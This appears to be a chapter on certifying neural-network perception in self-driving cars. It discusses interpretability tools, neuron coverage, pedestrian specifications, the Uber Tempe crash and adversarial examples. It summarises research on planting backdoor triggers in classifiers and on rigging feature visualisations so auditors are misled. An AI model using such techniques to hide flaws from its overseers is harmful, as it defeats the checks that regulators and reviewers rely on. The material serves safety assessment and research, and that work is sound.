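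They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only some of the participants about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
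| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty classifier's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, but none of these groups clearly rejected it. Only people who had the warning and used TCAV did. TCAV measures how much a label depends on a concept that the user supplies, so somebody has to think of the hospital tag first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a different way of scoring explanation methods on this task and concludes that some may detect unknown cues.

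An engineer who suspects that a pedestrian detector relies on shadows can test this without a saliency map, by editing the shadows out of some images and counting the misses. Inspecting the network would help most with faults that no one has thought to test for.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) set up a contest of this kind in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 faults in an ImageNet classifier by altering a small fraction of its training images. A pasted patch triggered four of the faults. For example, the classifier labelled images with a smiley emoji pasted on them "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Another four depended on the style of the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin. The last four used ordinary objects. After the researchers relabelled some training photographs that happened to contain a fork, the classifier labelled 30.8%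 of images with forks "cicada". A pedestrian detector with a fault like this might miss some people carrying umbrellas.

The researchers first gave 16 saliency tools an image with the patch already in it. Most of the tools struggled to mark the patch better than an edge detector did. The researchers then tried nine tools that construct images to bring out the faulty label, which don't need a photograph containing the trigger. They showed the results to 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and 100 for all nine together, and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best tools, people were right far more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but no tool led them to the right answer more than half the time, and none worked for the style faults. Pictures of units inside the network helped less than pictures of the output unit for the faulty label.

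Real reviewers would have a harder task, because they wouldn't have a list of eight options to choose from. Casper and colleagues add that planted faults tend to create unusually strong associations, which should make them easier to find than natural ones. They also caution that 12 faults and a multiple-choice survey are a narrow basis for dismissing a tool.

They also tried to automate the reading by giving the same questions to CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text, but it did worse than people. Current AI systems are much more capable, so this result is a poor guide to how well they would do. Still, even a better reader can't recover information that the tool left out of its pictures, and the pictures seem to have contained very little about the style faults. An AI system could instead experiment on the classifier by changing images and recording the labels. That may well find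 more faults, but it is a form of testing, so it doesn't show what the classifier does with images that the system did not try.

### Synthetic pictures of a unit's job

Several of those nine tools relied on feature visualisation, which starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise one unit's output. If the result looks like a swirl of feathers, for example, people conclude that the unit detects feathers.

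*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make visualisations of its units show almost anything. The researchers built a circuit of six units whose final unit responds to feathers in photographs but looks like a doughnut detector in visualisations. One of the six units distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy, and its output determines whether the feather signal or the doughnut signal gets through. Attaching copies of this circuit throughout the last layer of an ImageNet classifier made the visualisation for every label wrong, but reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

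Few manufacturers are likely to do this, so the researchers also examined an unmodified network. If a synthetic picture of a cat shows how the network handles cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. But in the first two-thirds of the layers, the activity it caused matched the activity from cat photographs only about as well as activity from photographs of other things, such as aeroplanes, did. The match improved only in the last third.

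There is also a mathematical reason for doubt, which the braking rule from the previous section illustrates. Suppose that distances run from 0 to 100 metres and closing speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second. The score 4v − d is highest for an object at 0 metres closing at 40 metres per second, and lowest for one at 100 metres that is not getting closer. The same is true of 5v − d. A reviewer who sees only these two extremes cannot tell whether the car brakes at four seconds or at five, though anyone reading the code would catch the error. Geirhos and colleagues prove more generally that even someone who knows a network's highest and lowest outputs, and the inputs that produce them, cannot reliably predict whether a new input will score nearer the top or the bottom.

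They recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but advise against using it to confirm a conclusion. They also say it isn't a reliable tool for an auditor, such as a regulator, who did not train the network. Cryptographers have proved more broadly that, for some kinds of model, a person can hide a flaw that no efficient inspection of the weights will find.

### Neuron coverage

Even if people cannot read the units, they can count how many of them the tests have used. Testers of ordinary code similarly measure structural coverage, which is how much of a program's structure the tests have exercised. Statement coverage, for example, is the share of statements that have run at least once. A programmer wrote each statement for a reason, so one that has never run either performs an untested function or is unnecessary.

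This measure is almost useless for a network, because every image goes through the same multiplications and additions. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the networks they tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed a replacement:

neuron coverage = neurons that exceed a threshold in at least one test ÷ all neurons

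Their tool altered images to activate more neurons while also making several separately trained networks disagree. A disagreement means that at least one network is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the images. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left for a picture of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version. This looked like a way to apply an established safety practice to networks, and the comparison with code still motivates work such as *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025).

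Network A from the previous section shows that full neuron coverage can mean little. An object 40 metres ahead and a closing speed of 10.5 metres per second give the first unit a value of −40 + 42 + 2 = 4 and the second a value of 40 − 42 + 3 = 1. With an activation threshold of zero, both units are active, so this single test achieves 100% coverage, and the car brakes as it should. But the test doesn't include an object that the car should ignore. Branch coverage, a stricter measure for ordinary code, would have required one. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) accordingly treats neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage.

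In *DeepXplore*, Pei and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes a face for a car when its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active, as they might be for a clown. A test set with one ordinary face and one red car would cover both neurons but could miss the mistake because it doesn't include a clown.

In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked whether higher coverage makes tests better. They took existing algorithms that search for altered images a network gets wrong, and added a term that favoured activating more neurons. Tests with higher coverage found fewer errors, used less natural images and produced a more lopsided mix of predicted labels. The researchers concluded that raising neuron coverage may not be a meaningful goal. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019)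 suggests that the errors earlier studies attributed to higher coverage were probably found by the search for wrong answers.

For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, argue that this is either trivial or hopeless for a network. If the units use a smooth function such as the arctangent, there are no branches and one test is enough. With ReLU, every unit is a branch, so 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible on-off combinations.

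The second half of that argument overstates the difficulty, since MC/DC does not require every combination even in ordinary code. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that includes a version of MC/DC and was tried on several networks, including TaxiNet, which helps guide taxiing aircraft. Engineers can therefore measure coverage, but they still need evidence that higher coverage means fewer dangerous errors. A 2019 paper reports the finding stated in its title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Researchers have kept proposing new criteria, and *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews one that accounts for layers and the distribution of neuron outputs.

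### Tracing requirements to neurons

Cheng and colleagues also proposed replacing the links between requirements and code with links between neurons and features. Engineers would record the conditions that activate each neuron. An assessor could then start from a requirement about wheels, for example, and find the neurons that respond to wheels.

In one study, researchers tried their approach on a network that suggests motorway manoeuvres, and reported that available techniques made it only partly understandable. Each of the network's 84 inputs, such as the car's own speed and details of the nearest vehicles, meant something to an engineer, whereas a single pixel in a camera image does not. Neurons that respond to both cats and cars would also be a problem, because linking such a neuron to a single feature would be wrong.

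Diehl soon took a different view in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018). He and Aravantinos discuss linking each weight to the training images that influenced it most, but they consider this feasible only in theory and irrelevant in practice, because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron. They propose recording the engineers' decisions instead. Engineers arrive at a network by trial and error, so each version should link to the previous one and to a score that shows an improvement. If an engineer adds a layer and the network then misses fewer pedestrians, an assessor can at least see why the layer is there. They concede that a developer could cheat by delivering the last attempt and claiming it was the first.

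Aravantinos and Diehl also want a written breakdown of the operational domain, with entries such as "roundabout" and "one-way street", and a link from every training image to one of these entries. An assessor could then notice if the training set had no roundabouts. The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected their paper in 2019, and they printed the reviews at the end of it. One reviewer liked the idea of linking each version to its test score, but objected that the breakdown gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements.

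## Requirements for recognising a pedestrian

Reviewers can check SMIRK's four-second threshold because a document gives the number. The requirement for the pedestrian detector is much vaguer. Salay and colleagues point out that a requirement such as "identify pedestrians" can be complete at a high level and traceable to the hazard it addresses. But a programmer would also need someone to specify which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

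*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* explains why requirements for recognising a pedestrian are so hard to write. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, who worked for the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch, wrote it soon after the standard came out in November 2011. Engineers rely on a model of the world to turn a safety goal into detailed requirements. For example, an airbag should open in an accident, but no sensor measures "accident", so engineers use a certain acceleration instead. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a pothole caused the same acceleration as a crash and set off the airbag. Still, engineers can specify an acceleration threshold and estimate in advance how often it will be wrong.

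For object recognition, developers have only samples, such as thousands of hours of labelled video. Spanfelner and colleagues call a model based on such samples underspecified. Reviewing and testing the learning software reveals little about whether the system meets its safety goal, because nobody has turned that goal into requirements a reviewer could check.

Their examples are mostly about recognising cars, but Salay and Czarnecki apply the argument to pedestrians. They cite evidence that rules can only partly capture people's everyday categories, which also need examples. Engineers train classifiers because nobody can write the missing requirement for a programmer to implement. More careful documentation can therefore reduce the gap but not close it.

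### What engineers can write down

A specification can consist of a precondition, which states when it applies, and a postcondition, which limits the output. For a function F and every input x,

pre(x) ⇒ post(x, F(x))

A specification is complete if it permits exactly one output for each legal input. SMIRK's braking threshold is complete because each combination of distance and speed gives one answer. A partial specification allows more than one output for some inputs.

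For a classifier that answers yes or no, Salay and Czarnecki use two kinds of condition. Anything that meets a sufficient condition is a pedestrian, and anything that fails a necessary condition is not:

sufficient(x) ⇒ F(x) = yes

F(x) = yes ⇒ necessary(x)

Their sufficient condition for a pedestrian is a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected. Their necessary condition is a height of less than 8 feet. The examples below apply both conditions to some awkward cases.

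| What the camera sees | Correct answer | Sufficient condition | Necessary condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheelchair user | Yes | Not met, so no answer | Met, so no answer |
| Person half hidden by a parked van | Yes | Not met, so no answer | Met, so no answer |
| Mannequin in a shop window | No | Met, so "yes" | Met, so no answer |
| Life-size person printed on a bus | No | Met, so "yes" | Met, so no answer |

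The specification leaves the classifier to decide how to label the wheelchair user and the half-hidden person, but the mannequin and the printed person are counterexamples to it. Salay and Czarnecki allow for exceptions by saying that their conditions hold "with high likelihood", so a reviewer can't treat a violation as proof of an error.

They also suggest rules about context, for instance that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window. But in a flat image, someone walking past the shop appears in front of the same window. A program that discarded every figure in that part of the image would discard real pedestrians, so it needs to estimate how far away the figure is.

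The height rule needs the distance as well. A camera measures height in pixels, and a program has to multiply by distance to get feet. If it places a 6-foot man at 30 metres when he is really at 20, he comes out at 6 × 30/20 = 9 feet, and the rule removes him. (Salay and colleagues had put the limit at 9 feet a year earlier, which would not have saved him either.)

Another kind of partial specification is an invariant, a change g to the image that should leave the answer alone:

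F(g(x)) = F(x)

A classifier F should still recognise a pedestrian when the scene shifts one pixel to the right or a little snow falls. However, no useful classifier can give the same answer before and after a shift for every image. SMIRK's images are 752 pixels wide, so shifting one to the right 752 times and filling the empty columns with black produces a black rectangle. If each shift left the answer unchanged, F(x) would equal F(black) for every image x, and the classifier would give all images the same answer. Engineers must therefore add a precondition, such as that the pedestrian stays in view, but this precondition uses the word "pedestrian", which they were trying to define.

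In practice, a test can start from a photograph that a person has labelled "pedestrian". That label is also the required answer when the same scene is moved slightly, dimmed or given a little snow. Invariants require the answer to stay the same under such changes. Without labels they establish very little, since a classifier that always answered "no" would satisfy them all. For a detector that also draws boxes, the corresponding requirement is an equivariant, F(g(x)) = g′(F(x)). If the pedestrian moves one pixel to the right, so should the box.

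Partial specifications are useful despite these gaps. Salay and Czarnecki propose using them to generate training images, guide training, and check the classifier's output while the car is driving. Researchers can also try to prove that a trained network satisfies such a specification.

### Defining a leg

The sufficient condition looks precise when written in logic. An image shows a pedestrian if it contains an object with parts l, l′, a, a′, t and h such that

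Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Head(h)

with l ≠ l′, a ≠ a′ and everything connected. A reviewer could check this formula and would notice if it allowed one leg to count twice. But the program receives pixels, so it needs a way to decide whether some patch of them is a leg. Legs come in trousers, long skirts and plaster casts. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem: the formula defines one unspecifiable category by means of four others. Defining a leg by its thigh, knee and shin would only add more of them.

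Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in AI at Stanford, said in 2015 that computer scientists could prove low-level properties, such as that a number stays within a range, but lacked the mathematical tools to state complicated requirements about the real world (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015*).

A partial solution is to describe the body in a form closer to images than logic is. A deformable part model represents a person as parts joined in a flexible arrangement, which a program can try to fit to an image. A reviewer can inspect the model to see which postures it covers. But engineers still train it partly from examples, so reviewers would check the arrangement of the parts and trust some of the rest.

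### Examples in place of a definition

A specification covers every input that meets its precondition, including inputs nobody has thought of, whereas a training set covers only the images in it. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a straight line that closely fits a few measurements of a sine wave. Between 0 and 0.5, for instance, the line y = x stays within about 0.02 of the sine, but at x = 3 the line gives 3 and the sine is 0.14. Adjusting the line's slope would not fix this, and the error can't be detected from the original measurements.

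Salay and Czarnecki add that dangerous situations tend to be rare, so even a representative data set contains few of them. Roads also change after the data is collected.

Engineers can specify the data by requiring images of people at dusk, in rain, in wheelchairs and behind parked cars, and an assessor can check that those images are there. Salay and colleagues propose using coverage as a surrogate for completeness, as in ordinary software testing. Engineers divide the possible inputs by characteristics such as lighting and posture, then collect images for the combinations. Ten characteristics with four values each give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Salay and Czarnecki therefore suggest collecting more images for the riskier combinations, which someone must judge in advance.

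The operational domain limits the conditions that the data must cover. Experts usually write it early in a project, as a list of permitted ranges. Separate ranges can be misleading, because a domain that permits rain and permits dusk also permits rain at dusk, even if every wet test drive took place at noon. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded operation instead. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measurements such as speed or altitude. The method gives every recorded point xᵢ a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 further away, and combines them:

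α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − αₙ(x))

If two records contribute 0.6 and 0.5 at a new condition, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the domain if α reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using held-back records, so that only a chosen share of them, such as 10%, falls outside the domain.

The method was tested on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose real domain was known. Over 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the real domain. But it accepted only 59% of the conditions inside the domain for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the records did not include large regions of it. Rejecting conditions inside the domain is safer than accepting conditions outside it. Another test left a region out of the data and measured how much of it each method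 wrongly accepted. The convex hull, the tightest shape without dents around the data, accepted 54.7%, while this method accepted 4.2%. Adding points from the region as counterexamples reduced the 4.2% to 0.55%.

Christensen and colleagues make clear that the result shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If test drivers had spent weeks driving into low sun, the domain would include low sun however many pedestrians the detector missed. The method also needs measurable conditions. It could establish that a car has been driven in light rain at 50 km/h, but it could not account for a pedestrian's appearance, which cannot be measured as a coordinate in the same way.

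### The crash in Tempe

Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, had a defined operational domain. They could drive themselves only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, in any light and most weather. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of them killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road, away from any crossing. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did.

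The car, a modified Volvo, had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The system labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and used the label to predict where the object would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
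| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It therefore kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was walking steadily across the road. It also predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was.

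The software generated a plan to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. It then held back braking for one second without warning the operator. Uber had added this delay out of concern that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After that second, the car could not avoid the collision within the system's braking limit. In that situation, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, and it did not allow full braking just to soften the impact. The car hit her at 39 mph.

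The operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

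Only one of the software's failings, its unstable labels, looks like faulty learned output. Even then, the right label is not obvious, because someone walking with a bicycle resembles both a pedestrian and a cyclist. The NTSB's explanation is not entirely consistent either. In one passage it says the software failed to label her a pedestrian because it had no provision for people crossing away from a marked crossing. Elsewhere it says the software could identify pedestrians in such places but did not assign them the goal of crossing.

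The rest was ordinary design, in which people decided to discard an object's tracking history when its label changed, to give pedestrians away from crossings no goal of crossing the road, and to delay braking. A walk-through that followed one object through a label change would have reached the step that discarded its history, and somebody could have asked why. Checking the code against its requirements would probably not have been enough, because the code seems to have done what Uber intended. Reviewers would have had to question the design itself. They would have had good reason to, since Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing mid-block.

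Rough arithmetic from the NTSB's figures suggests that the system's design mattered more than the wrong label. The car was about 48 metres away when the system first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. Within the system's braking limits (deceleration that increases by 5 m/s² each second, up to 7 m/s²), it could have stopped in about 42 metres. If the software had predicted her path at that moment, she might have survived despite the wrong label.

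Uber later changed the software to keep the tracking history, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and act without the delay. In Uber's own simulation, a newer version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That version also labelled the pedestrian correctly, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from better design and how much from better recognition.

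### Requiring the car to detect any obstacle

One objection is that a car should not hit anything, so it doesn't need to know what a pedestrian is. Salay and Czarnecki take this objection seriously because detecting every obstacle includes detecting every pedestrian, and obstacle detection is their example of a task that needs no learning. They suggest running a programmed obstacle detector alongside the classifier. Safety would depend on the detector alone, and the classifier would make the driving smoother.

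The Volvo in the Tempe crash had something close to this, its own emergency braking system. Uber switched it off while Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. Because Volvo's system did recognise pedestrians, the result supports having an independent backup more than it supports ignoring categories altogether.

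A vehicle that stops for every obstacle will sometimes brake unnecessarily. Spanfelner and colleagues describe a radar that cannot measure height and may therefore mistake a drinks can or a gully cover for a car. Engineers could make the system ignore stationary objects, but then it would also ignore someone who had fallen in the road. A better sensor would distinguish the can from a car, but engineers would still have to balance false braking against missing real hazards. For example, Spanfelner and colleagues mention the dummy cars that developers use in tests, which look like real cars to a sensor but do no damage when hit. An unnecessary stop at walking pace is only a nuisance, so "stop for any obstacle" is a sensible rule for parking but not for motorway driving.

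A car also has to predict where pedestrians will go. Uber's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but she was not yet in the car's lane, so the car had to predict that she would enter it. Her past positions would have shown where she was heading, however the system classified her. But someone standing still at the kerb has no recent movement to predict from, and an obstacle detector cannot distinguish them from a post of the same size, even though the car should slow down only for the person.

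## Images people cannot tell apart that a classifier labels differently

SMIRK's time-to-collision code treats closing speeds of 12 and 12.1 metres per second alike, and a tester can rely on this because the code has no boundary between them. Szegedy and colleagues, whose random mixtures of units cast doubt on reading a network unit by unit, reported in the same paper that image classifiers can label nearly identical images differently. A tester therefore cannot assume that a detector that finds a pedestrian in one photograph will also find her in a copy with some pixels a shade lighter or darker.

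### Searching for the nearest wrong label

Take an image x that a network f labels correctly, with every pixel value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and choose a wrong label l. The researchers looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

Here ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the second condition keeps the result a valid image. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so they minimised a combination of two things:

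c · ‖r‖ + L(f(x + r), l)

The loss L is low when the network gives the label l. A larger c keeps the image closer to the original. The researchers tried different values of c to find a small r that changed the label. The arithmetic is nearly the same as in training, but this search lowers the loss by adjusting the image's pixels instead of the network's parameters.

The search found a close, misclassified image for every sample they tried. An image of this kind, which someone has altered slightly by search so that a classifier gets it wrong although people see no relevant change, is an adversarial example. For AlexNet they measured the average distortion over 64 images, defined as

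√(Σ rᵢ² / n)

with n = 150,528, the number of values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. It came to 0.0065. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is a typical change of about 1.7 levels per value, which people can't see. AlexNet nevertheless labelled a whole set of altered photographs, of quite different things, "ostrich".

Others have repeated the search with similar results. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a mean distortion of 0.0107 over 112 images for VGG16, another ImageNet classifier. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), the standard search failed on about 0.5% of images, and a cruder method found changes for those.

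Random changes to an image are far less harmful than changes found by searching for ones that cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues added heavy random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to handwritten digits, and the classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly. Changes found by search, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

The researchers also tested whether digits altered to mislead one network would mislead another. They trained two networks on sets of digits with no images in common. Changes made for one network caused the other to misclassify 5.9% of the digits, and 43% after the researchers amplified the changes. The 5.9% rate is low, so the smallest changes were mostly specific to one network, but 43% is too high to attribute to the quirks of one training set.

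### How many tiny shifts add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only addition. Consider the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

It answers "pedestrian" if the score S is above zero. Someone who wants to lower the score may shift each value by at most ε. The best choice is to lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. Each shift then counts in the same direction, and the score falls by

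ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a shift of one level (1/255), the fall is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9.

If a tester shifts each value up or down by one level at random, most of the shifts cancel out. The typical effect on the score is then ε · m · √n, or about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller.

If an image has a score of 1, the chance that random one-level shifts push the score below zero is less than 10⁻⁹⁰⁰. A tester who tried only random shifts would almost certainly never see the label change, and could conclude that the classifier is perfectly stable. But someone who knows the weights can change the label by shifting 25,500 well-chosen pixel values, about 17% of the total, by one level each.

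For a linear classifier of images with n pixels, a change found by search is √n times as effective as random noise of the same overall size, whatever the weights are. The digits have 784 pixels, so for them the factor is 28. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that noise about 17 times as large as the searched changes still left half the digits correctly labelled.

Neural networks aren't linear, but many of those that use ReLU consist of linear pieces. If a network is close enough to linear around an image, one calculation should be enough to find a damaging change. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed

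r = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

where ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. This fast gradient sign method turned a photograph of a panda into a "gibbon" with changes of around one level. On handwritten digits, with larger shifts of a quarter of the full range, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, and its average confidence in the wrong labels was 97.6%.

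"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also describes a test on a linear classifier that only had to tell handwritten threes from sevens. Altering the images raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The classifier has 784 weights and a constant, and anyone can print the weights as a picture and see what each one does. Making a classifier readable therefore wouldn't by itself make it treat similar images alike.

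The linear explanation has two problems. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed networks along the line from an ordinary image to its altered copy. The two images lay in different linear pieces, and the network's slope changed more often in that direction than in random ones, the opposite of what Goodfellow and colleagues had assumed. This refutes the claim that the network is linear over that distance, but not the arithmetic, because small effects can add up even when the slope changes. The second problem is that a shift of 5.9 matters only if it is large compared with the usual gap between scores. Larger images contain more evidence about what they show, so that gap could grow with n too. The explanation also leaves open why training produces weights that make the gap so easy to cross.

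### Patterns that work but that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples exploit patterns that help the classifier on ordinary photographs. In their account, training leads a network to use anything in the images that predicts the label, including faint patterns that people never notice.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number. For a classifier with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y · g(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if this average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust. The size of a pedestrian's outline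 would be robust, because shifting pixels one level barely changes it, while a faint texture might be non-robust.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cats, dogs and trucks. They took each training image, picked another category at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it that label, and stored it under the new label. To a person, the resulting training set looks full of mistakes, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally.

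In a harsher version of the experiment, every image in a category was given the same wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled as cats. The features a person would recognise in these images were therefore consistently paired with the wrong label. The new network still classified 43.7% of the ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned something from the small alterations that also holds for real photographs.

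This would explain transfer, because two networks trained on different photographs of dogs can pick up the same faint patterns, and a change that disturbs those patterns will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the altered images. The kinds that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original changes.

Proponents of this explanation acknowledge that it is incomplete. They point to adversarial examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that contain no such useful patterns. A network trained on those examples learns nothing of value. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are useful in any general sense, and argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn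 good representations from them alone. The linear and non-robust accounts are compatible, because the first explains how small shifts can add up to a large one and the second explains why a network would give weight to the pixels involved.

If the non-robust account is even partly right, a reviewer who wants to know why a detector recognised a pedestrian might get the true answer and still be unable to judge it, because the pattern the detector used means nothing to people. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as networks rely on such patterns. A high test score would not rule out this reliance, since the patterns help to produce the score.

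### What "indistinguishable" means

Researchers usually measure how much an image has changed by its pixel values, which is a poor guide to what people see. If a photograph of a picket fence is shifted one pixel to the right, nobody will notice, yet many of the pixels along the edges change from nearly black to nearly white. A much smaller change in pixel values can be visible if it is concentrated in one spot. The average distortion of 0.0065 that fooled AlexNet corresponds to a sum of squared changes of about 6.4, which is invisible when spread over the whole image. The same amount could turn two black pixels white, which would leave a visible speck.

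People are not completely immune to such changes either. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a blurring step to ten networks to imitate the eye, then searched for image changes that fooled all ten at once. They showed the altered images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds and had them choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The changes, of up to 32 levels out of 255, were visible, but someone with time to look would still recognise the animal. For comparison, the researchers also added the same changes upside down, which keeps the amount of disturbance the same but means it no longer fits the picture.

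*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of this design. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the searched changes than with the upside-down ones. This may have happened only because the searched changes hid an important part of the animal. The researchers therefore showed people two nearly identical copies of one photograph for as long as they liked, with some changes as small as 2 levels. People had to say which copy looked more like a cat, for instance, even when the photograph showed something else. They chose the copy that networks also favoured more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in two others.

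Psychologists disagree about how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could reliably predict the labels machines would give to images ranging from television static to photographs of objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and found that the agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for details such as the answer options. Many of those images were obviously artificial, so we can learn little from either result about images whose pixel values change by only one or two levels.

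The dispute hardly matters for certification, because the correct label stays the same. A person in the road is clearly still there after a change of two levels. A slight lean towards "cat" in a forced choice is also very different from failing to see a pedestrian.

### What a passed test says about its neighbours

The argument that such images weaken certification goes as follows.

1. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the images a car will encounter. Counting only the copies of one AlexNet-sized image in which each value stays the same or moves by one level, there are 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ of them, a number with more than 71,000 digits.
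2. A test is therefore useful only if it supports a conclusion about images that nobody tried.
3. With ordinary code, the text supports that conclusion. Between two tested speeds, the reader can see that no line treats them differently.
4. With a classifier, nobody can see the boundaries, and a search finds a wrong label next to almost every image.
5. A correct label for one image is therefore no guarantee for any particular image close to it.

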